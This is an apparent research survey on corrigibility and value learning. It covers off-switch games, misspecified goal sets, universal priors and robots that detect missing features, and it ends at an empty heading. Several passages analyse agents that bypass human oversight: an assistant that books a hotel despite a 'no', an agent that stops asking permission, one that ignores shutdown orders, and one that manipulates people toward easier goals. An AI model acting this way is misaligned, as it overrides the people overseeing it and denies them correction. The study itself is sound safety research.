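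Third, Russell maintained that the agent would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. He described an agent that starts with a weak prior, which commits it to very little, and converges gradually. A weak prior leaves room for correction if it spreads its probability thinly over a set of goals that includes the right one, but not if every goal in the set is to make paperclips of some colour.

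Defenders also argue that an agent with a long future can be patient. If it has a billion years ahead of it, taking a thousand of them to learn one more fact about its goal uses only a millionth of its time. That is a good reason not to act rashly on a half-learned goal, but patience won't help the agent learn a goal to which it assigns a prior of zero.

Giving the operators more ways to respond also helps. Suppose an agent has 100 days to work and proposes making paperclips on the first. The operators tell it to shut down, so it concludes that paperclips are wrong. But it thinks there is a 10% chance that they want staples, which would be worth one point a day. It expects to gain 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points by staying on and asking about staples the next day, so it doesn't shut down. If the operators can also answer "wait", they will do so when they dislike the proposal but might want something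 else. They will then order a shutdown only when nothing the agent could do is worth more than being off, so the agent has no reason to ignore the order.

That works for an agent that believes its operators always choose correctly and whose goals allow for the possibility that everything it could do is harmful. So whether fully updated deference is dangerous depends, as the sign error did, on whether the set contains the right goal and whether the agent interprets people correctly. If both are true, learning leads the agent to what people want, but otherwise it removes the doubts that made the agent defer.

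### Right goals, wrong weights

Correction can fail even when the right goal is among those the robot considers possible. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the human cannot get the robot to build design Y if the robot initially assigns design X a probability above two thirds.

Their general formula shows how bad this can get. Suppose k moves are equally good for someone who wants Y, m moves are equally good for someone who wants X, and all k are among the m. If the robot gave Y a prior of b, then after seeing one of these moves it gives Y a probability of at most

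mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

The human can get the robot to build Y only if b is more than k / (m + k). In the building game, k is 1 and m is 2, so b must be more than one third. If m were 10, b would only have to be more than one eleventh, because a move that suits Y would be stronger evidence for Y. If m and k are equal, the robot learns nothing from the human's move and builds whatever its prior favors.

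Their improved robot assumes that the human is trying to be understood. It imagines a person dealing with a simpler robot that learns by the formula above and usually does what it thinks best. Suppose the prior on Y is 20%, a correctly placed block earns 1 point, and a misplaced one loses 1. The imagined person can then expect the following combined scores from their own block and the robot's next one.

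| What the person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Design X | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| Design Y | 0.68 | −0.24 |

People do better to start on top if they want X and at the side if they want Y. If people always choose the higher-scoring option, the improved robot can identify the right design with certainty after one block.

Where a person puts a block is weaker evidence of their goal when people choose less reliably. If people who want Y nearly always start at the side, and people who want X do so only 10% of the time, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in Y from 20% to 71%, and it builds Y. If people who want Y start at the side 71% of the time, and people who want X do so 39% of the time, the belief rises only to 31%, and the robot builds X again. The guarantee also requires that every goal have moves that are best for that goal alone, and that the human lose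 nothing by choosing them.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge an earlier criticism that such robots may be more sensitive to whether people really intend to teach them. They reply that the robot at least responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. This reply is convincing for goals in the set. But if the human wants a third design that the robot doesn't know about, then after one block at the side, the simpler robot is still uncertain, while the improved one is certain that the human wants Y.

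### How many wrong answers can deference survive?

Prior weights also matter when an answer may mislead a robot. Neth returns to Rob, the AI assistant considering booking a hotel for Alice, and supposes that her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which booking is good for Alice, and L the expected loss from those in which it is bad. Booking at once is worth G − L. Deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because a misleading answer cancels a good booking or lets a bad one through. If booking at once is better than doing nothing, deferring pays only when

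ε < L / (G + L)

In Neth's main example, Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. There is a 90% chance that she would like it, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance that she wouldn't, with an average of −5. So G is 40.5, L is 0.5, and deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.5 / 41, or about 1.2%. The same calculation for other ranges shows how quickly this threshold falls as Rob becomes more confident.

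| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Booking at once | Deferring, with no misleading answers | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | none |

In the last row, Rob's set has no goal under which Alice would object to the hotel. The third row is almost as bad, although his set includes the possibility that she dislikes it. In practice, giving an objection too little weight can be as harmful as leaving it out.

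Rob never objects to hearing Alice's answer, because more information can't lower the expected utility of its choice, but it does object to being bound by the answer. An operator therefore can't infer from an agent's willingness to listen that it will obey. For example, if 2% of answers are misleading and Alice says no, Rob still thinks there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Since she would gain far more from a good stay than she would lose from a bad one, Rob calculates that booking is worth about 2.8 points and books anyway.

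Neth grants that it is reasonable for Rob to overrule a doubtful answer if Rob's prior is reasonable. But assistance games were supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Making Rob believe that people never give misleading answers isn't a good solution either, because it would make Rob worse at any task that requires an accurate model of people, such as negotiating.

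Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. The standard proof that they should applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation for a realistic agent, which may know that it can only approximate Bayes' rule.

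### When the agent knows things its operators don't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption and finds that an agent may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human even if both have the same goal.

In one example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither the human nor the AI can tell the other what they know.

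| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the human should approve on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2 on average, and refuse on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. Always asking is therefore worth 1. The best plan, worth 7/4, is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The human then knows from being asked that the code is modern.

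If the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, there is a best plan in which it always asks. But Garber and colleagues construct a game in which giving the human more information makes the AI ask less often. The game has three versions of an operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the AI's best plan is always to ask. When the human sees the whole number, the AI does better to run one type of code without asking, and the value of the game rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send the human more messages can also make it ask less often, unless it can send enough of them to share everything it has observed.

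In these games, the agent skips the question only when doing so improves the expected result by the goal that both players share. Garber and colleagues point out that this goal may not capture everything the human cares about. Suppose legacy code also destroys the backups on version 1.0, which lowers the human's result by 10 points, but the table leaves backups out. Running legacy code on version 1.0 is then worth −7 instead of 3. The human's true average result is −0.75 if the AI follows its best plan according to the table, and 1 if the AI always asks, because the human then refuses on version 1.0. Asking would have protected the backups even though the AI's goal doesn't include them, but the AI stopped asking because asking brought no benefit by that goal.

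Some later designs therefore give the agent a reason to ask even when it doesn't doubt its goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer game in which the agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. The reward it learns from gives it an incentive to ask. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts the game of Garber and colleagues and proves that a small, fixed set of utilities is enough to make an agent corrigible in a single round.

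## Can the set simply include every possible goal?

An agent that has never considered the neighbours' peace and quiet may buy a loud machine without asking. The obvious remedy is to include every possible goal. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, surplus features made a robot more obedient, which seems to support this.

### Two sets that try to leave nothing out

The simpler candidate contains every reward function on a finite list of situations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses such a set, where a goal can assign any number from −1 to 1 to each pair of a state and an action. A uniform prior over these numbers gives every region of the set some probability.

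An even prior also treats each number as independent of all the others. Suppose a warehouse has 30 shelves, each full or empty, which makes about a billion possible states. If the operators tell the agent how much they like one state, it learns nothing about the others, even those that differ by a single shelf, so it would need about a billion answers. Until it gets an answer about a state, opposite goals cancel and it has no preference about that state.

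The more ambitious candidate contains every utility function that a computer program can calculate, and gives a goal with a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. This adapts the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff invented for predicting sequences. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, suggest it for working out what goal an observed system is pursuing. The probability of a series of actions is then

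M(actions) = Σ w_u π_u(actions)

where w_u is the weight of goal u and π_u(actions) is the probability that someone pursuing u would act that way. No term is negative, so M is at least w_u π_u for every goal in the set. If the true goal has a 100-bit program, M never falls below 2^−100 times the probability given by a forecaster who knew the goal from the start. In logarithms, the agent's forecasts cost at most 100 bits more than that forecaster's over its whole life, or 0.0001 bits per choice after a million choices.

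This is a strong guarantee about predicting what people do, but the agent may still not learn what they want, since different goals can lead to the same actions.

Even this set has to leave some goals out. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for agents that give some probability to every computable environment, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values only if it is bounded. A goal such as "one point per staple, without limit" therefore needs a cap. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose pressing a button on day t earns 1 − 1/t and never pressing it earns nothing. The agent should press eventually, but waiting another day always earns more. Requiring utility functions to be continuous excludes such cases.

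### Nobody can run the full calculation

Carey calls Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible value functions "quite intractable". In the warehouse, the number of goals that only sort states into good and bad has more than 300 million digits. The sum over all programs is worse, because no program can compute it exactly. Orseau and colleagues tested their method with four goals, one for each colour of balloon the system might be heading for. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that learns its utility function from rewards and suggests a Solomonoff-style prior for that function. The paper's experiment used ten utility functions, and it leaves open the choice of a suitable class.

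The best reply is that an agent can approximate. The assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans without listing them, because houses have structure and a few blocks of a wall are evidence about the rest. If the researchers had chosen every block of every plan at random, watching the human would have taught the assistant nothing about the blocks still to come.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set grow during a conversation. For example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to "vanilla cake for 12" and later adds "no dairy". After each round, a language model proposes new sets of goals, compares them in pairs and keeps those that fit the conversation better. Any goal that people can put into words could enter the set, but it has no influence until the language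 model proposes it. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or converges.

So intractability doesn't rule out very large sets, but designers would need shortcuts outside the set to direct the search. Carey's worry about bugs would then apply to those shortcuts, which would also have to let the agent learn whatever matters in every future situation where its values might be wrong.

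### Why simplicity doesn't find the right goal

With unlimited computing power, an agent that watched people for long enough would predict them almost perfectly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it still couldn't tell what they want.

Suppose we model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The agent sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

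For example, a manager orders staples every day except Friday, when she orders paperclips. All the readings below predict her orders perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What she is like on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but careless on Fridays | Staples are good | She wants staples and slips up once a week |
| Produces these orders whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
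| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each order she places, 0 for any other | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each order she places, 0 for any other | She always does what she least wants |
| The first planner, but working against its reward | Staples are bad | She hates staples and fails to avoid them |

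A preference for simple explanations favours the three absurd readings in the middle, although it would normally help with this kind of problem. Applying a planner to a reward is a simple step, so no reading can be much shorter than the shortest description of her orders. The absurd readings add only a few lines to that description, while the sensible reading has to add facts about her biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of such details. If the account takes 1,000 extra bits, the simplicity prior favours an absurd reading by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. No observation can change those odds, because both readings predict the same behaviour.

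The last reading is about as short as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite.

The result depends on the programming language, because program length does, and in a contrived language the sensible reading could be the shortest. But to choose that language, a designer would already have to know which reading is sensible. The claim that sensible readings are long is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. Their argument against easy repairs is stronger. The absurd readings still count as simple when running time is measured along with length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd readings, but not a patchwork that uses one of them for half the situations and another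 for the rest.

People often work out what others want and agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and that a designer could build such assumptions in. Looking inside the decision process might also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he will win. These goals are opposites but lead to the same call. Someone who could read her calculation could tell which goal she had by whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided they knew what its variables stood for.

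The theorem is less of a problem for an agent that only has to forecast edits. Under all five readings of the manager, the agent would forecast the same next goal, so it can prepare for that goal without knowing what she wants. The problem arises when the agent treats the edit as evidence of a deeper goal and acts on that deeper goal instead.

### What if a later goal uses a concept the agent lacks?

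A set containing every function on a list of states is complete only for that list. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world with a better one that has different states.

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. To carry the goal over, it needs a map φ that gives the probability that each new square corresponds to each old one. The utility of a new square is then the average utility of the old squares it maps to.

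De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map ψ in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. If T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ give the effects of action a in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ give what the agent sees, the two maps should minimise

Σ [D(T₁ᵃ‖ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ‖φT₁ᵃψ)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the squares, and the sum runs over the two actions. Suppose φ matched the fourth new square with the second old one. The old model would then predict that a step to the right leaves the agent in the middle of the corridor, when it actually reaches the end. The formula penalises that error heavily. Matching the fourth new square with the third old one gives the right prediction.

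A computer search from random starting points found several candidate maps. The best one matched the new end squares with the old end squares, the second new square with the second old square, and the fourth new square with the third old square. It split the middle new square about evenly between the second and third old squares. The table applies this map to de Blanc's goal and to two others.

| Goal, with its utilities for the four old squares | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
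|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the third square (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Go as far right as possible (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The old goals carry over quite well, but a new goal may not correspond to any of them. Suppose the operators later want the agent to stand exactly in the middle. Under this map, every goal from the old model gives the middle square the average of its two neighbours' values, so none gives the middle a higher value than both neighbours. The agent's set contained every possible goal for four squares, but the agent still could not prepare for this one.

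De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. Defining goals in terms of the agent's raw inputs avoids the problem, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. But then a picture of staples held up to the camera would satisfy a goal about staples as well as real staples would.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a better reply in *Embedded Agency*. They observe that people value things like tables and chairs, which exist only in high-level descriptions of the world, and so keep their values when physicists revise their theories of atoms. Most edits to a staple factory's AI will probably use concepts that its designers already had. But high-level concepts can also split. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of an assistant whose designers taught it to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Once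 the assistant can build emotional rapport, users may approve things they would otherwise have refused. Explicit approval then no longer guarantees a choice free of manipulation, and the original goal doesn't settle which of the two counts as consent. Goals in ordinary language are easier to amend than goals over a fixed list of states, but someone still has to notice that a concept has split.

### Wants that don't form a ranking

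Every set so far contains only goals that rank outcomes by a number. Spizzirri objects that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not doubt about whether the person has one. The objection draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

A numerical goal can't express some preferences. Suppose the operators of a website consider a moderation policy A that favours free expression and a policy B that favours users' safety, and find neither better. They then improve A slightly by fixing some factual errors, producing A+. They prefer A+ to A but still find neither A+ nor B better. No utility function fits these judgements, because it would have to give A and B equal numbers and A+ a higher number than A, which would make A+ better than B.

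*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. It argues that the mechanisms organisms use to tell good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so they can't be reduced to one utility function. Part of its case is that values are extremely complex and mostly implicit. This doesn't count against a universal set, which includes functions of any complexity, though an inability to rank some options does.

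A designer can represent the website's operators by a set of utility functions, just as one can represent a moral theory that only ranks options. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem, because an agent must eventually act, and choosing one policy brings back some weighting of the values. That is right for an agent that has to moderate the site today, but an agent waiting for an edit can keep both policies available without ranking them. It has to weigh one against the other only when keeping both is impossible or would mean sacrificing something else.

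### The weights do the protecting

A full set also contains goals that nobody should help to achieve. For every goal of curing a disease, the set includes a goal of spreading it, whose program is only a few bits longer. If an action is forbidden whenever it sets back any one goal, almost every action is forbidden. If the agent instead keeps options open for a weighted average of goals, it may guard a stockpile of nerve gas as carefully as it guards a hospital, because the gas is useful for so many goals in the set.

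The result therefore depends on the weights, and simplicity is a poor way to set them. Suppose every goal's utilities run from 0 to 1, and that the goal of filling the warehouse with paperclips has a 50-bit program while the goal of serving the customers well has a 500-bit program. The paperclip goal then gets 2⁴⁵⁰ times as much weight. The agent would accept the worst outcome for the customers in exchange for a gain in paperclip utility of less than one part in 10¹³⁵. This agent still satisfies Armstrong's condition that it care about every possible utility "at least a bit", so meeting the condition does not protect the customers.

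Evidence can make up the difference. If each of 450 choices is twice as likely under the customer goal as under the paperclip goal, the odds become even. That is not much evidence for a system that watches people all day. But an agent that acts before it has this evidence may destroy what the customers need.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of weights can determine what an agent does, though their result concerns possible environments instead of goals. They study AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which gives positive probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward. They pick an arbitrary policy and put a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the ordinary environments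 together have a tenth of the weight of this one. AIXI then gives the threat a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, so deviating is worth at most about 0.09. As long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying, it obeys. It never tests the threat, so the probability never changes. The weights therefore make AIXI follow whatever policy Leike and Hutter chose, even though it still considers every computable environment.

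Such priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the damage. They also explain that the choice of programming language matters more for acting than for predicting, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of prediction errors, but no similar limit holds for AIXI's actions.

Unlikely goals can also dominate a decision if they are easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can leave people alone or manipulate them into pursuing something easier. Suppose leaving them alone is worth 10. Manipulation is worth only 9 under the goal they probably have, but 200 under a goal that counts whatever they now pursue as what they want. If the agent gives the second goal a probability of 1%, manipulation is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, so the agent manipulates them. A larger set is more likely to contain a goal like this.

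A sensible compromise is to give 99% of the weight to the kinds of goals people have actually stated and 1% to the universal prior. Every computable goal then has positive weight, and the universal part adds at most about 0.015 bits to the agent's total prediction loss. But including every goal this way achieves very little. A 500-bit goal that appears only in the universal part gets 1% of 2^−500, which is too small to protect a staple factory. If the designers want the factory to survive, they have to think of it, or of something close to it, when they set the other 99%.

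### An agent smaller than its world

To learn a goal from people's behaviour, the agent needs hypotheses about the world as well as about goals, because behaviour depends on both. Even a set that includes every possible goal won't make the problem realizable if every available model of the world is wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is the normal situation for a real agent. Bayesian theory describes an agent that is like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and could in principle consider every possible version of it. A real agent is part of the world it models, so an exact model of that world would have to include the agent and the model itself, and wouldn't fit inside the agent. The agent also affects what it predicts, which they compare to mapping a road for a construction crew who will read the map and then build the road somewhere else. Similarly, operators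 who see an agent's forecast of their next edit could make a different one.

The problem is worse when the world contains other capable agents. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI may lie outside the first one's set, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. In game theory, the "grain of truth" requirement is that each player gives some probability to the other's true strategy. Reflective oracles can meet this requirement, but only for agents with unlimited computing power. These oracles are theoretical devices that answer questions about machines like themselves and randomise where a definite answer would create a paradox.

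Even when the true hypothesis isn't in the agent's set, the universal prior still guarantees that the agent's predictions won't fall far behind those of any hypothesis that is. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent's probabilities can then be badly calibrated and its estimates of hidden quantities can be wrong. A person's goal is a hidden quantity, so value learning needs a guarantee that the prior no longer provides.

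They also allow that a small agent might hold a correct hypothesis but be unable to work out its implications. "Do what is best for the customers" could be in the set, and be right, without the agent knowing which orders it predicts. The agent can't use Bayes' rule to give the hypothesis credit for predictions it hasn't calculated.

One way forward is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis limits the possible outcomes without fixing their probabilities, and an adversary chooses freely within the limits. The learner aims to do as well as someone who knows the true limits and prepares for the worst. When the limits are linear equations and some further conditions hold, the paper gives an algorithm that runs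 in reasonable time and whose average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds. Several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

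## Can an agent notice that no goal in its set fits?

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup too close to a woman at a table, and she pushes it away. The robot's set of possible goals covers only the cup's height above the table, and her push happens to lower the cup a little. An ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup lower, so for the rest of the task it carries the cup lower but just as close to her. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show that being uncertain about the goal is not enough, because a learner that only compares the goals in its set does not allow for all of them being wrong.

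### Estimating confidence along with the goal

Their robot assumes that the person picks an input u, such as a push, with probability

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / ∫ exp(−β C_θ(u′)) du′

where C_θ(u) is the cost, by goal θ, of the motion that results. If β is zero, every input is equally likely. The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks the best input, so a high β here means few mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in the obedience simulations of Milli and colleagues. Most methods fix β in advance. This one treats it as a second unknown and updates both together:

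b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Suppose a person can choose between three motions, and one of the robot's goals gives them penalties of 0, 1 and 2. If she picks the motion with the lowest penalty, the evidence favours β = 3 over β = 0 by about 3 to 1. If she picks the one with the highest, it favours β = 0 by about 140 to 1. When a motion has the highest penalty under every goal in the set, the robot's estimate of β falls under every goal. At β = 0, all goals predict the input equally well, so the robot's beliefs about the goal don't change.

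*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) calls β the robot's "situational confidence" and extends the method to full demonstrations. It proposes that the robot raise a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below some threshold ε. It also fixes the length of the weight vector θ at 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, and a low β would not indicate a poor fit.

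The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react to a push, so the researchers estimate β from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Take a two-dimensional push with λ = 1. If the woman pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, only the downward part was needed to lower the cup, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 9) = 0.11. If she pushes 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways, β̂ is 100. The robot then adjusts its weights by

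θ̂′ = θ̂ − α × w × [Φ(new path) − Φ(old path)]

where Φ adds up the features along a path, α sets the speed of learning, and w is the probability that the known features explain the push. Ordinary methods set w to 1. Bobu and colleagues worked out how w should depend on β̂ from recorded pushes whose purpose they knew.

### What the tests found

In the demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's set contained 19 goals, each a different weighting of efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

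| What people tried to do | In the robot's set? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Nothing, with low confidence in every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that they were protecting the laptop, with high confidence |
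| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right goal from all 12 |

The third row is worrying because some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a wrong goal explained them well and β stayed high. In the last row, the set included the right goal, but people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula rewarded lowering it to table height at once. The method can't tell this kind of error, a wrong model of how people move, from a missing goal.

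In the user study, 12 participants corrected a robot by pushing it. The study used four tasks, and in two of them the robot lacked the feature that people were asked to correct. In those two, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired motion than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. One would expect this, because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what people want.

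### A larger set takes longer to fail

The more goals a set can express, the more likely it is that one of them explains any single input. An agent therefore needs a lot of varied evidence to notice that none of them fits, which Bobu and colleagues consider a fundamental limit.

Suppose a factory manager always picks the quietest of four production plans, and minimizing noise isn't one of the goals in the agent's set. Each goal in the set ranks the plans in its own way, unrelated to noise, so the quietest plan has a one-in-four chance of being the best by that goal. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent discards a goal the first time that goal fails to predict the manager's choice.

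| | Two goals | A million goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first choice fits no goal | 56% | practically zero |
| Goals expected to fit after one day | 0.5 | 250,000 |
| Chance that some goal still fits after three days | 3% | practically 100% |
| Goals expected to fit after ten days | practically none | about 1 |
| Chance that some goal still fits after 13 days | practically zero | 1.5% |

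The short estimate of thirteen days assumes that the manager faces new plans every day. If the manager faces the same four plans each time, the 250,000 goals that fit on Monday will always fit. Allowing for mistakes makes the agent even slower to notice that no goal fits, and in a set with every possible reward function, some goal always fits. Following the advice to give an agent as many features as possible therefore makes it slower to notice the features it still lacks.

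### What to do after the flag goes up

Bobu and colleagues list several responses. If the robot and human are working together, the robot can stop and ask. If the robot is doing a task near someone who occasionally corrects it, it might ignore any correction it can't explain and carry on.

Dismissing corrections is tolerable for a robot with a cup, but it would be a terrible rule for an off-switch, because the less an agent understood its operators' objections, the more readily it would ignore them. A safer rule separates what a correction makes the agent do now from what the agent learns from it, so the agent can stop when told to without concluding anything about why. The robot with a trial period that Milli and colleagues tested goes further and obeys from then on. It doesn't need to understand an order to follow it, but it has no guidance when nobody is giving orders.

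A third response is to ask what is missing. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, built a robot that does this when β̂ falls below the threshold. It asks for "feature traces", in which a person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable. A neural network φ learns to score states so that earlier ones in a trace get higher values, assuming that

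P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the experiments, give 7,410 ordered pairs of states when each state is compared with the others in its trace. Another 90 pairs teach the network to treat all the starting points alike and all the end points alike. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push it couldn't explain to set the weight.

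On three tasks, each with one missing feature, this robot learned rewards closer to the true one than a network trained on full demonstrations did, regardless of how much data they had. In a simulated study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features nearly as well as an expert, but the researchers had told them which feature to teach. The researchers acknowledge that someone who wants the robot to be less unsettling might not know how to demonstrate "comfort". *Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with an easier case, in which the robot has the right features and asks for more demonstrations of the ones people taught poorly.

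The main problem for an agent awaiting an edit is timing. It infers a low β only after a human gives input that fits its goals badly, and operators who don't yet want staples have no reason to object when the agent wrecks Staples United. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also describes an offline version, in which people teach each feature separately before they teach the reward. This could protect the factory in time if someone thinks to teach a feature for staples.

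### A hypothesis called "none of these"

A designer could instead reserve some probability from the start for goals that nobody has thought of. The statistician Leonard Savage defended this idea to George Barnard, a fellow statistician who doubted it. Savage said that one can complete any list with a "something else" hypothesis, as long as one honestly believes that it is rather improbable (reprinted on the blog Error Statistics in *G.A. Barnard*, 2014).

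But such a catch-all makes no predictions, because nobody can say how a person would act if all we know about her goal is that it isn't on the list. Suppose the catch-all starts with a probability of 5%, and the manager's latest orders had a probability of one in 1,000 under the listed goals together. If the orders had a probability of one in ten under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to 84%. If they had a probability of one in 100,000, it falls to 0.05%. The result therefore depends on the designer's guess about an undefined number.

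In an exchange reprinted in a second post, *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician Dennis Lindley argues that one can reason conditionally, assuming the truth is on the list. Barnard objects that the probabilities then no longer have a proper total, so one can't compare them across experiments. Lindley's argument helps even less for an agent choosing actions, because an agent that reasons as if its list were complete behaves exactly like one without a catch-all.

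Bobu and colleagues in effect give the catch-all a stand-in prediction. When the known features don't explain a push, their model treats the resulting change in those features as random noise around the robot's current path. This prediction is crude, but it allows "none of these" to be weighed against the listed goals.

Assigning utilities to the catch-all is harder. Suppose the loud machine is worth 20 points on average under the listed goals, and the catch-all has a probability of 5%. If buying the machine is worth −1,000 under the catch-all and not buying it is worth 0, the agent won't buy it, because 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31. But "some other goal" doesn't imply that the machine is bad, since an unlisted goal might equally require it. If the catch-all gives every option the same utility, it doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. A designer could give the agent a reason to ask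 first by assuming that people will choose better than it does whenever the list is wrong, but that assumption wouldn't help an agent working alone decide what to spare.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, describe the catch-all by a set of probability assignments instead of one. When someone proposes a new theory, it splits off from the catch-all, leaving a smaller catch-all. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

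### Adding a goal without disturbing the old odds

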